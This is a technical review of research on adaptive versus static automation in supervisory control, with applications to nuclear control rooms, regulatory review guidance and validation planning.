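Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, report one of the strongest results in favour of adaptive over static allocation. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen from the drone, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever an icon moved on a map. Each person completed four manual, four static and four adaptive missions.

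In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at that point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. The table shows the average results, and its first three rows cover the second half of the missions.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
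| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to respond to own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition was significantly better than the static one on every measure except situation awareness. Parasuraman and colleagues report a 54% improvement in noticing map changes, but the improvement calculated from their averages is 35%, or 15 percentage points.

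Adaptation seems unlikely to have caused this improvement. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, the participants fell below the threshold and the software took over, giving them the same help, at the same moment, as in the static condition. When the researchers left out the participants who had gone without help, the results of their statistical tests didn't change, so the difference persisted among people for whom the two conditions were practically identical. Chance or some unnoticed difference in procedure seems a more likely explanation. The static condition also wasn't strictly static, since its automation switched on according to a schedule.

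Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) used performance to raise and lower the level of automation throughout a task. As O'Hara and Higgins describe it, participants monitored several drones and analysed the images they sent back. Software combined participants' performance on several tasks into one score, adding automation when the score fell below one threshold and removing it when the score rose above another. With adaptive automation, participants analysed images better and reported lower workload and better situation awareness than with static automation. Their other tasks showed a similar pattern, but not all the differences were statistically significant. In a 2012 follow-up by Calhoun and colleagues, participants again worked faster and more accurately with adaptive automation, but the differences in workload and situation awareness were not significant. Participants trusted static automation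 slightly more, but that difference was not significant either. O'Hara and Higgins don't give the size of any of these effects.

A change in the level of automation may help simply by making people pay attention. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this possibility with two groups in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The level changed with performance in one group and after set amounts of time in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, as one would expect if change itself were responsible for the benefit. However, the level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of what triggered the changes. Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked experiment to do so.

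In 2014, Miller, Miller and Calhoun compared two triggers for changing the allocation, a score that treated all tasks equally and one that weighted them by priority and frequency. Performance and workload were about the same with both, but participants preferred the weighted score and found its changes less disruptive.

In 2010, Ting and colleagues tested a task closer to plant operation. Graduate students managed a simulated cabin air system, keeping oxygen, temperature and humidity within their normal ranges. The automation had five configurations, which controlled more or fewer of these quantities. The students performed better and felt less strain when their brain and heart signals determined the configuration than when their errors did. O'Hara and Higgins call the error-triggered system non-adaptive, but by their own definition a change triggered by operator performance is adaptive.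 The experiment is therefore better read as a comparison of two adaptive triggers, in which the earlier, physiological trigger worked better.

### Switching according to task demand

Some experiments left the operator's state out of the trigger and counted the work instead. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) had students direct a ground robot on reconnaissance missions, with manual, static or adaptive automation. The adaptive system set the level of automation by the number of targets on the display. O'Hara and Higgins summarise the results as mixed:

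- When demand rose, the students' detection of threats suffered less with adaptive than with static automation, but it also suffered less with no automation at all.
- When demand fell, they detected threats better with adaptive automation than in either of the other conditions.
- Noticing changes on the map did not depend on the type of automation, and neither did workload. Cosenzo and colleagues suggested that even the easier periods may have been too demanding for a workload difference to appear.

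In a 2011 follow-up with similar tasks, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that higher levels of automation helped whether demand was high or low, which removes much of the reason for changing the level. Switching levels also harmed performance when demand was high, probably by distracting people who were already very busy. This is a serious problem for adaptive allocation, because workload triggers switch levels during busy periods. The finding strengthens the case for triggers that act before the work arrives, such as those based on plant events.

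Other researchers have also found that switching can itself be disruptive. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) had students play the video game Tetris, with or without a projection of where the falling block would land. Turning the projection either on or off during play disrupted the students' mental rotation of the blocks. In the hardest version, students performed better after gaining the projection than after losing it, while in the easiest version they performed worse. The switches followed a schedule, so some may have come at moments that a sensible trigger would have avoided. Le Blanc and Oxstrand cite a 2006 robot-control experiment by Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar in which situation awareness dropped immediately after a switch. That system switched according to predicted workload, so scheduling unrelated to need can't be the whole explanation.

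De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) obtained a more favourable result in a more realistic simulation of several unmanned vehicles. Their static automation was always on, while their adaptive automation worked only when participants had many vehicles to control. Participants detected targets equally well in the manual, static and adaptive conditions. But they had better situation awareness, lower workload, more confidence in themselves and slightly more trust in the automation when it was adaptive than when it was static. If these effects are real, people benefited from automation that was switched off in quiet periods, though not in the detection task it was meant to support.

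### Which tasks benefit

Part of the inconsistency may come from differences in what the automation did. Kaber and colleagues (2005) tested this with students who cleared aircraft for landing in a simplified air traffic control task. As a secondary task, the students monitored a gauge. When they began to neglect it, automation took over one part of the main task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, or carrying out the decision. When they had attention to spare for the gauge again, they resumed manual control of the main task.

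Performance was better when automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed or decided. Le Blanc and Oxstrand list this result among the comparisons with manual control, so it is weak evidence that adaptive allocation is better than static allocation. The four kinds of help can still be usefully compared with each other, because the same trigger controlled them all. They may have differed because a person taking over an unfinished analysis has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it, whereas a list of completed actions is easier to check. For a burst steam generator tube, this would favour automating the isolation steps during busy periods and leaving the diagnosis to the crew.

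Taylor and colleagues (2013) found a similar result when they varied the kind of mental work that automation supported. Students drove a simulated ground vehicle, looked for threats and watched a map for changes. Adaptive automation produced better performance than static automation when it supported the kind of work that was overloading them. When automation supported another kind, it helped much less and sometimes increased workload. A trigger based on total workload would miss this distinction, since it can detect that an operator has too much to do but not which task is the problem.

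### Leaving the switch to the operator

Operator command did poorly in one of the few experiments that included an intermediate static level. Sauer, Nickel and Wastell (2013), as described by Le Blanc and Oxstrand, used a simulated process control task to compare a system that let operators choose the level of automation with three static systems: manual control, decision aiding, and operation by consent. Because operators tended to choose low levels of automation, the adjustable system produced the worst performance except when the automation failed, when it was about equal to operation by consent.

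In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues directly compared operator command with a performance trigger as ways to change the level of automation. People who supervised several vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves, but their workload was higher. The study had no static condition, so both versions may have been worse than a fixed level.

Li and colleagues (2013) compared four versions of allocation in one experiment: static allocation, operator command, a performance trigger, and a hybrid in which either the operator or the performance trigger could change the configuration. In the hybrid, operators could override the system's changes. Students moved a simulated robot arm to a target, planning its path, choosing cameras and steering with hand controllers. Automation helped them avoid collisions and follow the path, either by guiding them or by taking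 control. O'Hara and Higgins report that the hybrid generally led to better performance and lower workload, and that participants preferred it to the other versions. When asked about the two triggers separately, participants preferred to give the command themselves because they felt more in control and because unexpected changes had sometimes confused them.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a trial for the US Army. The researchers assumed that automation would be adaptive and studied how it should hand tasks over. They tested 24 qualified Army aviators on a set of simultaneous desktop tasks, using a model of workload to govern the automation. In half of the sessions the system switched the automation on by itself, and in the other half the pilot decided. The researchers also varied whether a display showed the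 automation's state and the reasons for its actions.

Voluntary handovers preserved the pilots' understanding of the situation much better than forced ones, with an effect size (η²) of 0.58. This is the proportion of the variation in scores associated with the difference between conditions. Voluntary handovers also led to better-calibrated trust (0.34). Contrary to what Vogl and colleagues had expected, the more informative display increased workload (0.35) and reduced situation awareness (0.29). The pilots were best off with voluntary handovers and the plainer display. These effects of handover design are large and were measured in professionals, but every session used adaptive automation, so the trial did not test whether the pilots would have done better with a fixed allocation.

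### Returning to manual monitoring

Most of these experiments measured performance while the automation was working. The main evidence on whether changing the allocation helps people notice automation failures comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants completed three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand, while automation handled the engine-status task. They also had to notice when the automation failed, which it sometimes did.

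In the middle of the second session, every participant in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to automation. In another group, participants did so only if they had been detecting too few failures. Control groups left the task automated throughout. All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups detected significantly more. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. If that figure is relative to the earlier rate, a person who had been noticing 30% of failures, for example, would then notice about 50%.

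In the first group, the change came at a set time, regardless of what the participants did. O'Hara and Higgins say elsewhere that scheduled changes don't count as adaptive automation, because neither the operator nor the system triggers them. Both groups improved, so the benefit seems to have come from the period of manual work rather than from adapting to the individual. A plant could provide that period by rotating tasks on a schedule, without sensors or trigger thresholds. A performance trigger could still spare operators who are monitoring well from an unnecessary change.

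O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage automation failures. This experiment measured only whether participants detected failures, and they didn't have to diagnose a complicated fault or bring a process back under control. Le Blanc and Oxstrand called for research on whether operators can resume manual control after working with an adaptive system.

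A later attempt to find the same effect failed. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (2013), which Mouloua co-authored, Stader, Leavens and colleagues divided sixty participants into five groups and had four of the groups return to manual monitoring halfway through. The return to manual monitoring had no significant effect on how many failures participants detected, although the groups were small and the study could have missed a moderate effect. It did find significant differences between two versions of the task software, so display design may matter at least as much as the change of allocation. Given both studies, the 66% figure looks more like one favourable result than a dependable estimate.

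Other studies of scheduled changes show what variety can do without a trigger:

- Kaber and Endsley (2003) combined a task of tracking and eliminating targets with a secondary monitoring task. The level of automation mainly determined performance on the main task and situation awareness, while changing the allocation mainly affected workload and the secondary task.
- In a simulated battle, McGarry and colleagues (2005) found that people made more accurate decisions with an imperfect decision aid if they had just worked with automation that only supplied information.
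- Hadley and colleagues (1998), whom Prinzel and colleagues cite, found a trade-off in rapid switching. Nine participants tracked best when the task changed hands every 15 seconds, the shortest cycle tested, but rated its workload highest.
- Ryser (2003) trained operators on a simulated methanol plant, some mostly under manual control, some mostly with high automation, and some with a different level in each trial. The last group best understood what the automation did.

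Ryser's result is the most relevant to static allocation because the level of automation never changed within a trial. Operators of a plant with a fixed allocation might gain the same understanding by practising with different levels in a training simulator.

### From students to licensed crews

O'Hara and Higgins concluded in 2020 that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, with exceptions that the research doesn't explain. They found its effects on workload and situation awareness less consistent. They warned that most of the participants were students or other non-professionals with little training, who worked on simplified vehicle or air traffic tasks, often on a desktop computer. A control room has far more displays, controls and alarms, and its crew trains for years to use them.

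These differences bias the results in more than one direction. Beginners may gain more than experts from help with a task they have barely learned, so the experiments may overstate the benefits. Beginners may also be more easily confused by a switch than a crew that has practised it, so the experiments may overstate the drawbacks too. Without help, participants in the 2009 drone experiment noticed fewer than a quarter of the map changes, so automation had much room to improve their performance. It would probably have less room to help a licensed crew following a familiar procedure.

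The pace of work also differs. Five-minute missions, or a task that changes hands every 14 seconds, are unlike a control room shift in which nothing happens for hours and a fault then develops over many minutes. A slower process gives operators more time to absorb a change of configuration, but over that time they may also forget which configuration they are in.

Most participants also worked alone. In a crew, one member can change the configuration without the others knowing, a risk that O'Hara and Higgins take from earlier work by Sheridan and Parasuraman. If automation takes over isolation steps from the reactor operator, the supervisor and the turbine operator also need to know, and an experiment with one participant can't measure whether they would. Using professionals solves only part of the problem. The Army aviators in the 2025 trial were experienced pilots, but they worked on a desktop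 task, a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Prinzel and colleagues had taken their tracking task from the same family of tasks more than twenty years earlier.

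## Adaptive automation in nuclear plants and how regulators review it

Nuclear designers have built or planned a few systems that change the division of work while the plant runs. O'Hara and Higgins describe three: the control system of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a French prototype called FITNESS, and the control room concept for NuScale's small modular reactor. All three are much simpler than the laboratory systems. None measures the operators' workload or performance, so every change comes from an operator's command or an event in the plant.

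### Three designs

General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a power generation control system that helps the crew run the plant in normal conditions. Operators choose between three levels of automation. At the manual level, they decide what to do and do it without help. At the semi-automatic level, the system monitors the plant and the operators' actions and gives advice, but doesn't control anything. At the automatic level, it performs the control actions itself. The system never changes a safety-related system. When an operation requires such a change, it prompts an operator to make the change by hand.

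The system also returns to manual automatically when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change such as a scram or turbine trip. Most of the experimental systems added automation as demand rose, but this one removes it at one of the busiest times for a crew. Operators who have been watching an automatic start-up may have to work out how far it had got while confirming that the reactor has shut down and looking for the cause.

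O'Hara and Higgins don't explain this choice. One plausible reason is that the automatic level is for normal operation, and a scram removes the conditions that a normal sequence assumes. For example, a sequence that kept raising power after a turbine trip would work against the shutdown. The separate protection system still starts the safety equipment, so the crew keeps the automation that matters most in the first minutes. Dropping to the semi-automatic level instead would help the crew only if its advice were right for a plant that had just tripped.

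It is debatable whether this system is adaptive. Operators switch it by hand, just like the ordinary manual/automatic control that O'Hara and Higgins exclude, and O'Hara and Higgins offer no evidence that operators choose its level according to their workload. The extra advisory level does little to distinguish it from ordinary control. The automatic return to manual fits the definition better, since the allocation changes in response to the situation. However, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 would also count as adaptive by that standard because it disconnected automatically, and this is unlikely to be what advocates of adaptive automation mean by the term.

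FITNESS fits the term "adaptive automation" better. Électricité de France developed it on a plant simulator as a prototype for its next generation of plants. The developers thought that any fixed level of automation would cause problems because the demands on operators vary, so they let operators decide during operation which steps of a procedure to automate. The displays formed a hierarchy, with the plant's goals and main systems at the top and individual components at the bottom. At each level, operators could call up the relevant procedures and automation, so they could hand over a large job or a small part of one. This is close to the delegation interface that Le Blanc and Oxstrand considered promising. O'Hara and Higgins found no published evaluation of the design. One experiment used the FITNESS simulator, but it tested the routine-failure trade-off rather than the design itself.

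When O'Hara and Higgins visited NuScale in 2016, its design had up to twelve 50-megawatt reactors operated from one control room. The NRC later approved a minimum crew of six licensed operators, which is feasible only with extensive automation. To keep operators involved, the designers divided start-up into sequences, with a checkpoint after each where operators verify that it has worked before starting the next. Automation also monitors the concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons in the cooling water, and recommends when to raise or lower it. An operator can accept, modify or reject the recommendation. Both arrangements are operation by consent. They are sensible but static, because the operator's role is the same every time.

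Two other features change with the situation. When a reactor trips, its alarm system automatically silences the alarms so that operators can concentrate on the important ones. The large overview display also rearranges itself to show information relevant to the cause of the trip. Silencing alarms counts as a small case of adaptive allocation because the task moves from the crew to automation. The new display changes what operators see but not who does what. A reviewer would want to know which alarms still sound after a trip, in case a second fault develops in the same unit.

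NuScale also planned for operators to perform some automated tasks by hand from time to time to preserve their skills. A similar scheduled return to manual work improved monitoring in the 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy.

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that the nuclear systems are all operator-commanded. Their descriptions contradict this, because a reactor trip changes the configuration in both the boiling water reactor and the NuScale design without a command from the operator. Nuclear designs therefore already use event triggers, but not triggers based on the operator's state or performance.

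### The Halden trial of a procedure assistant

Computerized procedure systems are a natural place to try adaptive allocation, because a procedure already divides the work into steps. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, use an industry standard to distinguish three types. The simplest systems display the procedure's text on a screen. Others also use live plant data to check whether a step's conditions are met, but cannot operate equipment. The most capable, which include adaptive procedure systems, can operate equipment and run whole sequences of steps.

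IFE's researchers have tested a simple adaptive automation system. *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Bisio and Bloch, 2023) describes an exploratory, qualitative study in which a prototype assisted an operator with a normal operating procedure. Fernandes and colleagues report that the prototype ran on a full-scope simulator and displayed an overview of the procedure, its progress and the relevant plant data. It performed most of the steps automatically. When a disturbance interfered with the procedure, it stopped, displayed what it had detected and left the operator to deal with the problem.

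In the first set of sessions, each operator had a short introduction and then worked with both the prototype and a paper copy of the procedure. Most operators began by checking the prototype against the paper, but stopped once they saw that it behaved as expected and that the important information was on the screen. A few returned to the paper for background when they had to fix an anomaly. In a second set of sessions, intended to evaluate situation awareness, the operators first learned about the system as a group and then worked individually, without the paper copy.

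Fernandes and colleagues take the difference as a sign that trust developed faster when operators experienced the adaptive features earlier, though they acknowledge that the sessions weren't designed to study trust. The group introduction might explain it equally well, since colleagues may have reassured the operators. It is also unclear whether faster trust is desirable. Operators who put the paper aside give up an independent check, which is safe only as long as the software is right. In a 2018 simulator study by Taylor and colleagues, which Fernandes and colleagues cite, operators using the computerized procedures of the AP1000 reactor double-checked every step and still sometimes missed wrong indications.

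The operators liked having automation for long sequences in normal conditions but tended to take back control in more critical ones. Bisio and Bloch report high acceptance and generally positive feedback. This helps a designer judge whether operators would tolerate such a tool, but it doesn't show that adaptation improved their performance. The account by Fernandes and colleagues gives neither the number of operators nor any performance scores, and mentions no comparison with a version that couldn't adapt.

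The adaptation was modest. As in the boiling water reactor, automation stops and a person takes over when something goes wrong, though the prototype made the handover less abrupt by showing an explanation on the screen and allowing time to think. But most of the laboratory experiments looked for a different benefit, relieving an overloaded crew, which would require automation to take on more work during a disturbance. Fernandes and colleagues plan to prototype automated procedures for emergencies, where such relief would matter most.

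### Estimating human error when roles can change

Before a plant can operate, its safety analysts have to estimate how likely the crew is to make a serious error and what the consequences would be, a process called human reliability analysis. Analysts usually represent an accident as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever equipment or a human action may succeed or fail. They can identify which branches depend on people when the allocation is static, but not when it is adaptive, because the same step may fall to an operator on one occasion and to automation on another.

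Fernandes and colleagues suggest analysing every step as if a person performed it, then adding variants for the points where control could pass between operator and automation. They warn that there may be many variants. For example, if automation either hands over to the operator before one of the steps in a ten-step procedure or never hands over, there are eleven variants. If either could perform each step, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

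The all-manual case is a convenient starting point, but it isn't necessarily the worst case, because an operator who takes over at the seventh step may not know what state the equipment is in, whereas one who performed the first six does. The harder problem, according to Fernandes and colleagues, is that nobody knows how much situation awareness and workload differ between the variants. Analysts can list a thousand combinations but have no data for assigning an error probability to each.

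The kinds of error also change. Traditional analysis looks for steps that operators might skip, but skipped steps matter less if software performs or tracks them. Other errors matter more, such as a slow transfer to backup procedures when the software fails. Fernandes and colleagues cite interviews and tests with nineteen participants from five Nordic control rooms, where automation starts up and shuts down the turbine in about six sequences with 50 to 70 sub-steps. Participants reported surprising behaviour when the turbine changed from manual to automatic operation, and found it hard to tell what they needed to do after an interrupted sequence. Both problems involved transitions in automation that has been in commercial use for years.

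An analysis should also allow for crews that depart from the procedure for good reason. The French N4 reactors have software that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. During a May 1998 incident at one of these reactors, Civaux 1, the operators decided on actions that the procedure did not require, and working outside the system slowed them down. In Massaiu and Holmgren's 2017 Halden study of complex emergencies, 67% of the crews' deliberate departures from the current procedure step had positive consequences. This is a reason to let crews overrule an adaptive procedure system easily, although the other third of the departures did not have clearly positive results.

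### What reviewers should ask

NRC staff use two main documents to review the human factors of a control room. NUREG-0711 covers the applicant's design process, and NUREG-0700 covers the resulting displays, controls and automation. Higgins and colleagues judged whether each relevant guideline in the two documents would work for an adaptive system.

Under NUREG-0711, applicants should assign each function to one of five levels of automation, from manual control to fully automatic, and then describe the overall role of personnel across all their functions. Higgins and colleagues judged both guidelines insufficient for adaptive systems, where the level and the role can change. A reviewer would therefore need a separate description for every configuration, covering which tasks the operators perform, which automation they monitor, and what they must be ready to take over. Each description should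 also assign these duties to individual crew members, because a configuration that looks reasonable for the crew as a whole could still give the reactor operator two urgent jobs at once.

NUREG-0700 is more useful on transitions. If automation can change without a request from the operators, the system should notify them early enough for an override, identify what triggered the change, and confirm when it has happened. Higgins and colleagues judged these guidelines sufficient but found that NUREG-0700 has no criteria for the override control itself. Advance notice is also impossible for some changes, such as a return to manual control caused by a scram, which comes without warning. For such changes, a reviewer should ask what the crew would have to do in the first minute and whether the displays show which steps automation has left unfinished.

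Higgins and colleagues identified no failures unique to adaptive systems and concluded that the existing guidelines on degraded equipment were sufficient. That seems too generous, because they warn elsewhere in the same report that a poorly chosen trigger may fail to change the configuration when it should, or change it when it should not. A static system has no trigger, so it can't fail in this way. Every sensor, display and controller might be working normally while the crew is in the wrong configuration, and tests that only simulate broken equipment would miss the problem.

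Reviewers should also be cautious about claims that adaptation helps crews recover from failures. Supplementary guidance in NUREG-0700 states that adaptive automation improves operators' understanding, situation awareness and ability to recover when automation fails. The evidence on recovery, mainly the 1996 experiment on noticing failures, is much weaker than this implies. An applicant who relies on this benefit should have to demonstrate it with trained crews.

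Guidance in NUREG-0700 favours configurations that designers define in advance. Even then, operators will get far more practice in some configurations than in others. In a plant that usually runs automatically, they could get the least practice in the manual configuration and then have to use it after a scram. NUREG-0711 does not currently include loss of skill as a validation measure, and Higgins and colleagues recommend measuring it when validating highly automated systems. They would also add measures of trust and teamwork and, for plants with several reactors, of whether operators neglect one unit while attending to another.

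Higgins and colleagues offer interim strategies for questions that existing criteria don't settle. Reviewers can adapt existing guidelines, apply general human factors principles, accept an applicant's test results in place of fixed criteria, or require the applicant to address the unresolved issues in the final validation. The last two are probably the most dependable, but they leave a great deal to settle in the final validation, when changing the design is expensive.

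The NRC has been working on newer guidance. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) repeats the established US definition of function allocation, which doesn't rule out an assignment that changes but gives a reviewer no reason to ask about one. The NRC staff review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, explains why an update is due. The current edition of NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, but the main technical basis for its section on function allocation dates from 1983. The staff looked for better, newer methods and found that many were qualitative and descriptive. These methods can help a designer think through an allocation, but the designer can't use them to calculate when a task should move between the operator and the automation, or how long it should stay there.

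In October 2024, the NRC proposed rules for advanced reactors that would require applicants to identify the plant's safety functions and show how the design fulfils them. Applicants would allocate functions to people, automation, passive features such as cooling by natural circulation, and inherent properties of the reactor. This could make adaptive allocation easier to approve, because having the wrong allocation for ten minutes is less dangerous if the core stays cool whatever the crew and the automation do. However, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* warns that passive features can still fail because of earlier human errors, such as a valve left closed after maintenance.

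In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has its own guide for inspectors, *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems*. The latest issue (2023) follows the allocation process in the standard BS EN 61839:2014 and has more extensive principles on the use of automation than the previous issue. A separate ONR guide on human-machine interfaces has an appendix on automated and autonomous assistive systems.

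### A small validation plan

In the final validation, trained crews operate the complete control room in a simulator. An adaptive system quickly increases this work. Suppose a system that helps with the isolation steps after a steam generator tube bursts has three configurations: manual, consent and automatic. In manual, operators perform every step. In consent, automation performs each step after an operator approves it. In automatic, automation performs the steps and reports them. Each configuration can change to either of the others, so there are six transitions.

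| What the scenario tests | Number of cases | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation with everything working | 3 configurations | 3 |
| Failure of the automation | 2 configurations that use it | 2 |
| A correct change of configuration | 6 transitions | 6 |
| A change that the situation does not require | 6 transitions | 6 |
| A required change that does not happen | 6 transitions | 6 |
| **Total** | | **23** |

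A static system that always used the automatic configuration would need two scenarios, one with working automation and one with failed automation. If the plan also covered a second kind of accident, the static system would need four scenarios and the adaptive system 46. If eight crews each ran every scenario and the simulator handled four runs a day, the static system would take eight days to test and the adaptive system 92.

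Few applicants would accept that, and most would try to shorten the plan. Allowing moves only between neighbouring configurations would leave four transitions and reduce the 23 scenarios to 17. But it would forbid a direct change from automatic to manual, which operators need if the automation malfunctions. Keeping that transition would bring the total to 20 scenarios.

Another way is to test several changes in one run. A scenario that goes from manual to consent, then to automatic and back to manual, covers three transitions. A second scenario in the reverse order covers the other three. Two runs then replace six, and the original total falls from 23 to 19. However, crews will start to expect changes, and a crew that misses the first one may be confused about the next for that reason alone.

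Crews' expectations are a bigger problem in the twelve scenarios with a wrong trigger, because a crew that has experienced one false change will watch for another. It would be better to give each crew only a few of these scenarios. If each of eight crews did three, there would be 24 runs, or two crews per scenario. Those runs might reveal a serious design fault, but they could not show how often crews would overlook a false change. Designers can check for rapid flipping between configurations without a crew by feeding recorded plant data into the software, although this can't show how a crew's workload would respond to each switch.

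Higgins and colleagues write that adaptive automation would not affect some parts of validation guidance, including how scenarios are identified and tests are designed. The general method may stay the same, but a reviewer still has to decide which of the 23 scenarios an applicant may leave out, and should base that decision on the consequences of each failure. The plan should keep the scenario in which control changes from automatic to manual during the isolation steps when no change is required, because a crew that missed the change would believe automation was still isolating the damaged steam generator when neither automation nor the crew was.

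## Why more automation is expected to make recovery harder

When automation stops partway through isolating a steam generator, operators have to notice that it has stopped, work out which valves are still open and close them by hand. These tasks are harder if they have only been watching. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate problems" with its operators. The usual approach automated the routine work that had taught operators how the plant behaves, and left them responsible for abnormal conditions, when they most needed that knowledge.

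### How operators fall out of the loop

An operator who closes a valve by hand expects the flow to drop and checks that it does, but one who watches automation close it may not check, and may not remember later that it closed. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, attributes part of the problem to the generation effect, people's tendency to remember what they have done themselves better than what they have only seen.

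Reliable automation also gives operators little reason to monitor it. If it has worked a thousand times, it is usually sensible to look elsewhere, especially when other tasks are waiting. Researchers call the resulting neglect complacency. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, this leads to an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

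Poor feedback hampers even operators who try to monitor. O'Hara and Higgins cite many studies in which displays gave too little information about automation's goals, current activity and performance. The operators' understanding of the plant then becomes outdated. They may know that automation is isolating the steam generator, but not which lines it has closed or that one valve was slow to respond.

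Manual skill fades too. In a 2013 safety alert that O'Hara and Higgins quote, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could make pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly.

When operators take over from automation, they have to update their picture of the plant, diagnose the failure and do the work it was doing, all while the plant keeps changing. O'Hara and Higgins add that crew members may have to change roles. Workload can therefore jump from very low to very high.

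Attention can drift within minutes, but a well-learned skill may take months or years to fade. Most laboratory experiments last a few hours, so they can test the effects of inattention much better than the effects of lost skill.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites early experiments by Wickens and Kessel showing that people removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris linked this to situation awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that makes or recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. This suggested that designers could limit the problem by automating a task only partly.

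Several of these causes appeared together in the Air France flight 447 accident. According to the official accident report, which O'Hara and Higgins quote, the loss of reliable airspeed readings in cruise flight completely surprised the crew. The pilot at the controls made excessive roll inputs and pulled the nose up sharply, and the resulting climb made the false airspeeds and warning messages even harder to interpret. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the pilots had failed to understand the situation and their cooperation had broken down, and each problem was making the other worse. But false airspeeds might also have confused a crew that had been flying by hand all along, so we can't tell from the accident how much of the difficulty came from automation.

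### What the trade-off predicts

The routine-failure trade-off makes four predictions about what happens as the degree of automation rises:

- Routine performance improves, as long as the automation works.
- Workload falls, also as long as the automation works.
- Situation awareness falls.
- Performance after the automation fails gets worse.

Testing whether more automation makes recovery harder requires ranking systems by degree of automation. Wickens and his colleagues do this across four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. The ranking doesn't show how much more automated one system is than another, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, software that gives a complete diagnosis but no advice automates more of the analysis than software that gives a vague diagnosis and suggests a few actions, but less of the action selection.

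The predictions also don't specify how steeply recovery worsens as automation increases. If it stays good up to a fairly high degree of automation and then worsens sharply, designers can get most of the benefit by stopping just short of that point. If it worsens steadily, every gain in routine performance comes with worse recovery.

Automation that makes recovery much harder may still be worthwhile if it rarely fails. In an invented example, automation saves two minutes on each of 1,000 runs but adds an hour to the one run in which it fails, so it saves more than 30 hours overall. But total time saved is a poor measure for a nuclear emergency, because radioactive water keeps leaking while the crew works out what to do.

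### Two experiments with a simulated life-support system

Some of the most detailed experiments used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other quantities within range. Participants had to diagnose faults in it and manage their effects.

O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2001 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which students worked with software at one of three levels of automation. At the low level, it guided them through finding the fault. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. At the high level, it also carried them out unless the student overrode it within 45 seconds. In 10% of trials, the software gave no help. O'Hara and Higgins report that performance in those trials got worse at the medium and high levels but was more consistent at the low level, as the trade-off predicts.

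A 2002 journal paper by Lorenz and colleagues describes the same three levels and failure rate, but it reports that software failures increased the time to identify faults more at the medium level than at the high level. They suggested that students at the high level, who did not have to carry out the recovery actions, had used the spare time to examine the fault. Both accounts could be right if the low level was best and the medium level worst.

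Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, doubted that this result has a clear interpretation. The 45-second limit put the high-level group under different time pressure, and practice had strong effects.

Their own experiment had the same four conditions as their 2008 study, which O'Hara and Higgins summarise. Fifty-six engineering students formed four groups of 14. One group always worked manually. The second had software that only diagnosed the fault, the third had software that also recommended actions, and the fourth had software that carried out the actions once the student approved. These three groups worked manually for a 40-minute block, used their software for the next three blocks, and returned to manual work for the fifth. Near the end of the fourth block, the software gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time.

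| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault, software working | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range, software working | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

As predicted, the most automated group did best while the software worked, and its workload fell the most. Without the software, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately or quickly they diagnosed faults. The only sign of harm was in controlling oxygen, which the two less automated groups did better than in the first block and the most automated group did slightly worse. The less automated groups had two more hours of practice because they had carried out the recovery actions themselves throughout. That fits the explanation based on skill, though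 Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak.

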